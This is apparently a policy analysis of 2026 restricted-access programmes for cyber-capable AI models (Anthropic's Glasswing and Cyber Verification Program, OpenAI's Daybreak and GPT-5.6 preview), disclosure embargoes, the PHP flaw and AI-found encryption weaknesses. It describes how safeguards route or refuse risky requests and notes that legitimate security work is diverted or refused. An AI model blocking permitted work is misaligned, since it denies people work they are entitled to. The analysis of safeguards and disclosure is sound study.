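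Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to object to part of a non-disclosure agreement (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). He understood that members had signed the agreement and that it stopped them telling other organisations about critical vulnerabilities. He argued that a large utility or hospital with access to Mythos should be able to tell smaller ones that run similar software what the model had found, because many of them might never get access or might not be able to afford to use it. He asked Anthropic to cancel that part of the agreement and urged OpenAI to allow the same sharing in its own programme.

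Anthropic disputed the description. A spokesperson told reporters that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that Anthropic had added confidentiality protections to the agreements because partners asked for them. According to Techzine, partners were worried about sharing sensitive findings and about becoming targets. Anthropic's account makes the partners partly responsible for the clause, but the clause would still have stopped a member from warning a neighbouring hospital. A company with many vulnerabilities in its software has reasons to keep quiet that its customers may not share.

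In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could disclose their membership. They could also share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. Gottheimer's office announced the change on 18 May as a response to his letter, while Anthropic said it had adjusted the agreements as the programme matured.

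The new terms let partners warn others but leave the decision to each partner. Some secrecy is still justified while a flaw is unpatched, but a small hospital may not need the details to protect itself. A warning such as "Take this machine off the internet until the supplier sends an update" would be enough, and it would help an attacker much less than the details would.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

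With Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic stopped limiting who could use the model itself and began limiting who was exempt from its safeguards. When a Fable user asked about high-risk cybersecurity or biology, the system sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately cautious and that some legitimate security work would also be diverted. Mythos 5 went first to Glasswing members, "in collaboration with the US government", as Anthropic put it.

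This is fairer than the April arrangement to most people, who have no use for an exploit and don't want to wait months for better coding help. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores on a benchmark of scientific work of 74.6% for Fable 5.2, the current public model, and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Those who lose out are mainly security and biology professionals who have not been vetted.

Until October, they had no published route to Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic opened the model to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only its less capable models. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set up three tiers:

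- Defense Access is for analysing malware, responding to attacks and confirming that flaws are real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- Red Team Access is for people who break into systems with the owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 approved users each. The target is two weeks, but reviews are running late because of high demand.
- Specialized Access is for testing things like power grids, flight software and the systems banks use to pay each other. It allows up to 25 users and has no target date, because Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government".

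Anthropic asks a security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access for a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can produce a recent report or client reference. It must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and login methods that resist phishing. A competent small firm could meet these requirements, and it can see them before it applies.

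An applicant that is refused keeps access to the public models and any lower tier it qualified for, and can reapply after seven days. But the rules describe no appeal to anyone other than the people who refused it. Anthropic can also review, narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

US officials also help decide which foreign organisations get into the top tier, Specialized Access. They would help review an application from a European grid operator, for example, and Anthropic has not explained what happens if it and the officials disagree. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier, while a newcomer has to show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Some members, such as a browser maker, might struggle to meet those requirements if they applied today, so being chosen in April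 may remain an advantage long after the original head start has ended.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI began with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels of access differed in May. In its example, a user asked for working attack code for a published flaw, to check that a fix had worked. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for vetted defenders wrote the code and a demonstration server to run it against. When the user then asked to try the attack on a live target, this version refused. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, went ahead. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than the ordinary model.

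Daybreak now has a Blue tier for defensive work, which individuals can join, and a Red tier for authorised attacks, which is normally for organisations. The most permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI says it weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor could be used to justify nearly any decision. The application form for organisations, *Request Daybreak Access*, lists only two requirements for joining, a complete and accurate form and a willingness to answer further questions. OpenAI also says that signing a contract or buying something does not guarantee access, which is some protection against selling places to the highest bidder.

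Applicants who fail get little explanation. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had turned them down even though the identity check had worked. They said Anthropic had verified them instantly and OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team. A support agent replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals". One anonymous complaint can't show how often this happens, but the agent was stating the rule at the time. OpenAI now sometimes offers a second attempt, but its support staff still can't override a refusal or describe the checks behind it.

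OpenAI has apologised for a technical error in its verification checks. It then removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their holders to apply again. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, whatever the applicant's qualifications.

### GPT-5.6, approved by nobody

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 was the least transparent of these arrangements. When it began on 26 June, about 20 companies had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to want to look at each customer.

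OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials decided, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. No one published criteria, and companies left off the list had no way to appeal.

Anyone left out of the preview could not be sure who had excluded them. Altman had told staff that the government would approve each customer, but in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote more mildly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. When the preview ended in July, a White House official denied that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios for *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT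 5.6* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

The official was right about the law. OpenAI complained in public that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, which was odd because the decision was entirely its own. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argued in June that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos.

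In the government's defence, officials had to assess a new model before their own framework was ready, and the 12-day wait probably did little harm to most excluded companies. A longer preview, or one that decided which of two competitors got a model first, would be more worrying. The company left waiting could fairly complain, and OpenAI and the White House could each blame the other.

| Design | Who decides | Published criteria | After a refusal |
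|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Anthropic, after talks with US officials and others | Code whose failure could be catastrophic, for most partners affecting over 100 million people; security requirements | No published procedure |
| Fable, for the public | Anthropic's automatic filters, request by request | Broad categories of risky cyber and biology work | A less capable model answers |
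| Mythos, through the Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Detailed evidence and security controls for each tier | Reapply after seven days; no published appeal |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | General factors; for individuals, also an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key | Sometimes a second attempt; support staff can't override the result |
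| GPT-5.6 preview, June to July 2026 | Disputed between OpenAI and the White House | None | Wait for the general release |

### Is it fair to go by reach?

Anthropic defends Glasswing mainly by arguing that fixing its partners' code reduces the risk for billions of users. This argument is convincing for software that updates itself. When Mozilla uses Mythos to repair Firefox, users in Nairobi get the repaired browser as soon as users in New York do. A lottery for places might have looked fairer, but it would have protected far fewer people.

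The argument is weaker for software that only one organisation uses. A regional hospital may depend on programs that a contractor wrote for it fifteen years ago, and no cloud provider will check those. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations were in Glasswing then, roughly one in a thousand at most.

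Choosing customers by the number of people affected also favours large countries. The national grid of a country with ten million inhabitants could not meet the 100 million mark even if an attack cut off everyone's power, while a software supplier with customers on several continents could meet it easily. Smaller and poorer countries benefit somewhat, since their governments also use Microsoft's and Cisco's products, but they depend on the suppliers' priorities. Anthropic said it intended to expand its geographical reach much further, and it described most of the organisations it added in June as providing infrastructure to many countries beyond their own. Counting the share of a country's people at risk, as well as the total, would rank some utilities quite differently.

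Some open-source developers and security experts wanted Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone, so that any defender could use it. Open-source software is a good argument for this, because volunteers maintain much of it and nearly everyone uses it. But attackers would have gotten the model on the same day, and they need only one flaw that defenders haven't fixed. Maintainers also had a more pressing problem than finding flaws. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

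If so, the volunteers needed paid help more than they needed the model. But Anthropic mostly offered credits for its own product. Its original offer was $4 million in cash and up to $100 million in credits. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million for open-source security, also in credits. Credits can help with writing patches, but tired volunteers still have to read the patches, and credits cost Anthropic less than their face value.

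### The seller picks the winners

Security companies had the most obvious commercial stake. Nolan lists seven whose shares fell on the news of Mythos in March. In April, Anthropic named two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as partners. It did not name the other five, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable. Any of those five may have been among the unnamed 40, but customers comparing suppliers could see only the published list.

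A firm that one lab doesn't choose can try another. In May, OpenAI listed SentinelOne among its partners, along with Intel and the software-security companies Snyk, Semgrep and Socket. As long as several labs have models of similar strength, no single lab can shut a security company out of the market. This gave firms little protection in April, when Mythos was well ahead of other models, and may give them little whenever one lab has a long lead. Smaller firms also have less to offer a lab than Cisco does, and may wait longer for access from every lab.

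Anthropic announced in August that it is letting security companies build Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use, which partly helps organizations that would otherwise wait longest for access. Customers of these products receive suggested patches or alerts but cannot give the model instructions, so a malicious customer has much less to misuse. This spreads the benefit more widely than vetting each hospital could.

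But it also gives Anthropic power over other companies' products. Under the current rules, a security firm needs separate approval for each product or service it sells using this access, and Anthropic sells a competing product, Claude Security, which scans code and suggests fixes. Claude Security was running on Mythos 5 on the day of the August announcement, while the partners' versions were "coming soon". This may only be because a company can add its own model to its own product quickly, but partners could still have lost sales in the meantime.

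Axios pointed out that selective access lets the labs earn revenue from dangerous skills while keeping them away from criminals, at a time when both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering listing their shares. A lab therefore gains financially by calling a model too dangerous for the public and selling it to a waiting list. Some of its first customers may also be part-owners of the lab, as Amazon is of Anthropic. These incentives don't show that either company chose anyone for the wrong reasons, and the published evidence includes no case where they did. Google's place in Glasswing is slight evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a company bent on hurting its rivals would have left Google out.

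Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, complained more generally to Fortune in April about how much depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". The reply is that there was no one else to choose the first customers then. No public body had a vetting process ready, the agency that would normally have helped did not have the model, and waiting for Congress would have left everyone exposed.

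That reply gets weaker each month. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, bringing together companies and the public sector, might be best placed to run the work in the long term, but in October it moved Glasswing's members into its own verification programme.

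## How long a head start lasts

Early knowledge of a flaw protects people only while attackers don't know about it. During that time, a company can repair its systems. Anthropic meant Project Glasswing's members to use their early access to Mythos for this purpose.

Security researchers have long handled such periods through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, and publishes only when a patch is ready or a deadline passes. Anthropic gives the usual deadline as 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to install it. The deadline also pushes the software's maker to fix a flaw it might otherwise leave for years. If many companies need the same patch, they usually agree on an embargo and release their versions together.

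An embargo can fail because a member talks or a spy steals the details. Even if nothing leaks, it can fail because someone else finds the flaw or a rival lab releases a model that lets any customer find it.

### A simple model

Some arithmetic helps to show when secrecy is worth it. The numbers here are only an illustration and don't describe any real flaw.

Suppose a lab tells a few companies about a flaw. Attackers obtain the same knowledge at a steady rate λ per month, so the chance that they still lack it after t months is e^(−λt). The companies fix their systems at a rate r per month, which leaves a share e^(−rt) unfixed after t months. Averaging that share over all the times at which attackers might arrive gives

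∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) · e^(−rt) dt = λ/(λ + r)

If λ = 0.1 and r = 0.3, on average attackers take ten months and find 0.1/0.4 = 25% of the companies' systems unprotected. But the companies own only a share c of all the systems with the flaw. If nobody else can fix theirs, the unprotected share of all these systems is c·λ/(λ + r) + (1 − c). With c = 0.5, that is 12.5% plus 50%, or 62.5%.

Now suppose the lab tells everyone. Attackers learn faster, say λ = 0.5, but every owner can start work, and r rises to 0.4 because owners can help each other. The unprotected share is 0.5/0.9, about 56%. The favoured companies are much worse off than under secrecy (56% unprotected against 25%), but the population as a whole is slightly better off.

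The result can reverse if some of the companies are vendors whose patches also reach people the lab never told. If automatic updates protect half of the outsiders at the same speed, c is effectively 0.75, the unprotected share under secrecy falls to about 44%, and secrecy does better. With these rates, the break-even c is about 0.59. If c stays at 0.5, secrecy does better only when attackers would need more than two years on average to catch up (λ below about 0.04).

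Among other simplifications, the model counts a power station and a personal blog as one system each. It also treats the rates as independent, although telling more companies both gets more systems fixed and creates more people who can leak. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so vendors can't quietly protect outsiders for long. The formula is still useful for sorting the evidence, because most disputes about embargoes are about λ, r or c.

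### How fast defenders fix things

Glasswing has produced the most evidence about r. In its first update, on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, but it gave some encouraging examples. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model.

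Anthropic's public figures on patches cover different software, the open-source projects that the company scans itself, so dividing one number by the other would be a mistake. A post on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, preserved the counts from Anthropic's dashboard for 22 May. The current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the counts for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
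|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Anthropic's models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates maintainers patched 532 flaws, about 100 a month, while an average of roughly 3,000 reported flaws were waiting for a patch. They therefore cleared about 3% of the queue each month, a tenth of the r used in the illustration. If λ stays at 0.1, three-quarters of these flaws would still be open when attackers arrive.

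The situation is probably less bad than it looks, because Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes and some reports are wrong or trivial. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the security firm VulnCheck compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer who leaves a minor bug for later may be making a sensible choice. But even when a patch exists, it protects only the users who install it.

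Anthropic also said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported, so the average presumably covers only those 75. Companies fix their own code faster. Anthropic's business customers used an older public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, since they didn't first have to get an outside maintainer to read a report.

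The slowest step often comes before the maintainer hears about a flaw. Six outside security firms check the models' findings, and by November they had confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers after such a check and another 3,225 without one. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates or bugs that maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says it is holding many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them. Secrecy protects nobody in those cases, because the person who could write the patch doesn't know about the flaw, so r is zero in the model.

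Reporting everything at once would not solve this. Maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down, and VulnCheck heard in June that software vendors' response teams felt overwhelmed too.

Outsiders can check some of this, with difficulty. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details that reveals nothing about them. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered them. The hashes are weaker evidence of when Anthropic knew, because the dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Garrity also found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when the dashboard listed 421. This may be partly because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure window closes. Some totals fell in November because many of the reported findings had turned out to be duplicates,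 according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

### How soon others find the same flaw

Two studies in 2017, long before AI did much of the searching, estimated how often separate parties find the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They estimated that after a year outsiders had found about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile, and that an exploit lasted almost seven years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined over 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL for *Taking Stock*, and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. The samples probably explain much of the difference, since people who hoard exploits prefer flaws that are hard to find, while many researchers search browsers for bugs at the same time.

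These estimates convert to a monthly rate, the model's λ, of between 0.005 and 0.02. At those rates, secrecy is the better choice in the illustration even if half of all systems never get a fix. A 90-day silence was a reasonable custom when rediscovery was that slow.

The cases from 2026 suggest that independent rediscovery has sped up a lot. On 11 August the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. OpenAI and Anthropic also separately discovered the encryption weaknesses that the NSA announced in December. These cases can't show how often rediscovery happens, because nobody hears about the flaws that only one party has found. But they are what one would expect when many teams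 use similar models to search the same important software.

Other labs also caught up with Mythos quickly. Mythos was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. On 4 June, less than two months after Glasswing opened, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a House subcommittee that a version of GPT-5.5 had solved one of the institute's complex ranges. He described the progress as part of a long-running trend, with no unexpected jump. Five days later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Nine weeks therefore passed between the announcement of the first partners and the first public release of a model of the same class, which is less than a single 90-day disclosure window.

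A rival's success doesn't immediately give criminals the same capability, since the public version may refuse to write attacks, as the ordinary GPT-5.5 did. But criminals may not need the best model. At the same hearing, Google's head of threat intelligence said that attackers were getting results from weaker models by wrapping them in software built for the job (Joyce 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). She also described a criminal group that had used AI to find an unknown flaw and build an attack on it. She said Google had worked with the vendor to patch the flaw before the group could use the attack widely. It was the only such case Google had confirmed, though she expected that there were others.

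In August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter urging companies to use "the defenders' window" while it lasts. They expected AI-enabled attacks to become more frequent and more complicated within months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Several of the signatories sell the tools the letter recommends, but the evidence on rival models supports their urgency.

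### Spectre and Meltdown, when companies knew before Washington

One of the best-known embargoes on a security flaw began on 1 June 2017, when Jann Horn, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in the way modern processors guess which instructions they will need next. A malicious program could use these guesses to read passwords and other secrets from parts of memory it should not see. The flaws, called Spectre and Meltdown, affected most computers then in use. Fixing them required changes to chips' internal code, operating systems and browsers, so the companies agreed to stay silent until 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Horn's report, instead of the usual 90 days.

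In the meantime, teams at Graz University of Technology and the German firm Cyberus Technology also discovered Meltdown, and Paul Kocher and his collaborators also discovered Spectre. They joined the embargo, so their discoveries did no harm, but spies who found the same flaws would have kept them to themselves. The secret came out because Linux, a widely used operating system, is developed in the open. Observers noticed its programmers rushing through a large, unexplained change, the technology site The Register published the story on 2 January, and the companies announced the flaws the next day.

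Intel had told some large customers about the flaws but not the US government. The Wall Street Journal reported that the customers included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, and that officials at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. A former NSA employee told the paper that the Chinese government almost certainly knew what Intel had told the Chinese companies. No public evidence shows that China used the information. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not alerted the government's computer emergency team because it had no sign that attackers were exploiting the flaws.

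That explanation misses the main reason for telling the government early, which is that officials can help people prepare before attacks begin. CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that advises the public on security flaws, had no warning either. It first advised replacing the affected processors, which almost nobody could do, and soon changed that advice. Smaller cloud companies had to work out their responses in public, and the developers of the FreeBSD operating system said they had heard about the flaws only in late December.

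In the model's terms, Intel kept λ low by telling few people, which also kept c small. Seven months passed without a known attack, but Intel did less well on r. In late January it told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they were making computers restart unexpectedly. More outside testers might have caught the problem, though each could also have leaked.

### PHP, October 2026

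The people protecting PHP told far more organisations about a flaw, and they had less time. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of its developers had seen the first signs of the flaw in 2024. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some data half built and later treat it as complete. Nobody then knew how to turn this into an attack. Each proposed fix broke something else, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

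Calif's report in August ended the argument by showing that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server running PHP without logging in. The fix changed 390 files. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the fix's final version to 18 October, and release was due on the 22nd.

PHP's developers publish source code, but most users get PHP from someone else, such as a Linux distributor or a cloud host. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the team gave distributors the patch early, helped prepare fixes for versions it no longer supports, and worked with companies such as Cloudflare on filters to block attacks on sites that had not updated. Close to 100 vendors knew about the vulnerabilities before the public did. A small shop that had never heard of the embargo could be safer because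 its web host was told early.

The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, until 20 October, when an anonymous post and screenshots of an attack tool spread online and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that they were real. One forum user later said they had not known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP brought the release forward a day, to 14:00 UTC on the 21st, and publicly told users to prepare, without describing the flaws. The rumours that spread in the meantime were right about the severity, but Daubois writes that the most repeated advice, to switch off one setting, applied to a second bug in the same release and not to the memory flaw.

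The security company Chainguard published repaired versions more than six hours before the new release time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said several vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that they had seen only people probing and failing. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with Adermann and argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, none could last, because someone is always probing. He is probably right that Chainguard should have waited, since the other distributors were still packaging their fixes and a published repair helps attackers work out what was broken.

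Lorenc's account of the previous Friday is harder to dismiss. After a researcher hinted to Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, the company found the flaw itself that night, using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities. Chainguard knew there was something to find, but after the 20th every attacker had the same hint and more. An embargo among 100 vendors has to keep even its existence secret. Lorenc says his company now handles hundreds of disclosures a day.

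Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches and three days before the public leak, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). It is unclear whether the attacker had inside information or had found the flaw independently. Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). If publication brings attackers within about three days, λ is roughly 10 a month instead of the illustration's 0.5, and with r at 0.4 about 96% of systems are still open when they arrive. On those numbers, publishing the details of a flaw before a patch exists is nearly always worse than silence. That doesn't apply to a bare warning, which owners can act on without a patch. On 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution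 (Greig, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026).

By 30 October Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. They had already worked for ten weeks and lost only about a day of preparation to the leak, which may be why it did so little damage. Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. In November PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, including one that their October fix had not fully closed, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

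## The encryption weaknesses of 2026, from private report to public warning

The weaknesses that AI labs had found in internet encryption are in the ciphers' mathematics, so US officials had no patch to release in 2026, unlike PHP's developers, who could end their embargo by releasing one. On 2 December the government told people to replace their encryption quickly but did not say which ciphers AI had weakened.

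### Who depends on these ciphers

Matthew Prince of Cloudflare told administrators who asked which systems to worry about to assume the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curve cryptography. These are the two main kinds of public-key cryptography, in which each party has a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone can see. A browser and a bank's server use such keys to agree on a secret code for their conversation, and the server uses its private key to prove that it belongs to the bank. Neither use is secure if someone can work out a private key from the public one.

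An RSA public key contains a number n = p × q, where p and q are secret primes, each typically about 300 digits long. A computer can multiply them in an instant, but finding p and q from n takes impossibly long by any published method. Elliptic curve cryptography starts from a publicly known point G. The owner picks a secret number k and publishes the point kG, which is G added to itself k times under the curve's rule for addition. Computing kG is easy, but on a common 256-bit curve, finding k from kG takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best published method.

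People trust both systems mainly because decades of attempts to break them have failed. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements in 2024. The most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. They rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The labs say their findings don't affect these standards. That protection is partly luck, since NIST chose the new mathematics with quantum computers in mind, not AI. Sabin and Olson report that Prince suggested calling the standards "post-AI" instead of "post-quantum".

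Anyone who has recorded encrypted traffic can keep it until there is a way to read it, and the NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting it. This matters most for information that stays sensitive for years, such as medical records or the names of a journalist's sources. Changing ciphers later won't protect messages that an adversary has already stored. The risk to digital signatures begins only once an attack works, when a criminal could forge one to pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

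A bitcoin owner spends coins by signing with a private key on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and anyone who computed that key could spend them too. Banks can often reverse fraudulent payments, but nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment. To replace the curve, the people who run the network would have to agree on a new signature scheme, and each owner would then have to move their coins to it.

### What Anthropic published in July

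The public had one early sign that AI was getting good at attacking ciphers. In July, Anthropic released two results that its restricted model, Mythos Preview, had helped produce (CyberScoop, *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*).

One finding concerned HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. Mythos, working with a human researcher, found a weakness that halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. Doubling the keys would restore the strength but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. The other finding concerned AES, the cipher that encrypts most data in transit once two parties have agreed on a key. AES works in ten rounds, and researchers often study a seven-round version to see how much safety margin is left. Mythos, working largely alone, made the best theoretical attack on that version 200 to 800 times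 faster. The attack would still need more than 400 octillion messages, and it does not work against the full cipher.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, briefed government and industry partners before publication, and coordinated the release with a NIST mailing list. Telling people in that order was easy because nobody's safety depended on HAWK or on seven-round AES. The company said it would be "prudent to consider" how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. Its private talks with the administration began that same summer, so the question may not have been entirely hypothetical.

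In public, the government was still talking about the threat from quantum computers. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14412 sped up the move to post-quantum cryptography, and at the end of September the NSA cited that threat when it announced new measures under the order for national security systems. If the talks had already covered weakened ciphers, the announcement gave contractors a valid reason to hurry but left out the more urgent one.

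### The NSA asks the labs to stop

According to VandeHei, the labs' progress "spooked" the NSA, and the administration asked them to pause this line of research, though he was not sure that all of them did. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report from the same day that all three had paused. Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November. The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November.

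It is unclear how much choice the labs had. VandeHei writes that the administration "asked" them, while the headline of Wheatley (2026) is *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*. Trump's order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing of models, and the reports cite no other legal power to compel the labs. But the labs had seen the government take Fable 5 offline that month, and a request from the NSA may have been hard to refuse.

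The October date is the best public clue to how long the head start lasted. If Anthropic stopped because of what it had found, it and the NSA knew at least a month before the public did, and quite possibly several months.

A pause helps the NSA because it leaves less for spies to steal and gives officials time to prepare. In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI defend this kind of testing without mentioning that they had reportedly stopped it. They write that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act" and that American labs "are not the only research labs". If a foreign lab is working on the same problems, an American pause doesn't slow it down.

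The pause may also leave defenders with less reassurance about the new standards. Filippo Valsorda, the cryptography engineer whose reading of the NSA's guidance became widely known in December, was reassured by Anthropic's work on lattices because it suggested to him that the labs were examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and had found nothing worse than a theoretical result. If the pause covers that work too, the labs have stopped checking the new standards just as organizations are moving to them. It isn't clear from the public accounts how far the pause extends.

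The NSA is also considering longer-lasting rules, including security clearances for some researchers, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

On Monday 30 November Anthropic published new research on lattices. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for attacking lattice problems, and that the company said nobody could use it for a practical attack. Outside cryptographers agreed, calling the research interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

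The weaknesses behind the December warnings concern ciphers that people use now, and the labs later said they were "unrelated" to the lattice papers. Anyone can read those papers and check the claims, so cryptographers could reassure people within days. Nobody could do the same for the other findings, because only a small group has seen them.

Many people confused the two, partly because rumours were already circulating, including claims that AI was close to solving P versus NP. This is the 55-year-old question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. A practical method for solving all such problems would undermine nearly all modern encryption. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more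 bombshells" and predicted that some of the resulting algorithms would break deployed systems. By that Monday the public had a real but harmless result, a news report that OpenAI had stopped some of its research, and rumours about something much worse.

### Four messages on 2 December

The NSA went first on Wednesday, with a release titled *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. The release was addressed to the owners of systems that hold classified information, and to their suppliers. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, which together with quantum computing posed "a significant threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that guidance published with the release told operators to find and remove several methods the government had not approved. Otto (2026) reported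 in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that some classified systems already faced a 1 January deadline under the NSA's existing rules.

On the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA issued a *Joint Statement on Recent Advances in Cryptographic and Cybersecurity Capabilities*. In the fifth paragraph of the text that the NSA posted, after several about American leadership, the offices wrote that AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

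The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts. They are compatible, because a weakness can be serious for a ministry whose information must stay secret for thirty years and still pose no danger to anyone's bank account this week. But readers had to work that out themselves, and those who saw only one statement got a very different impression from those who saw only the other.

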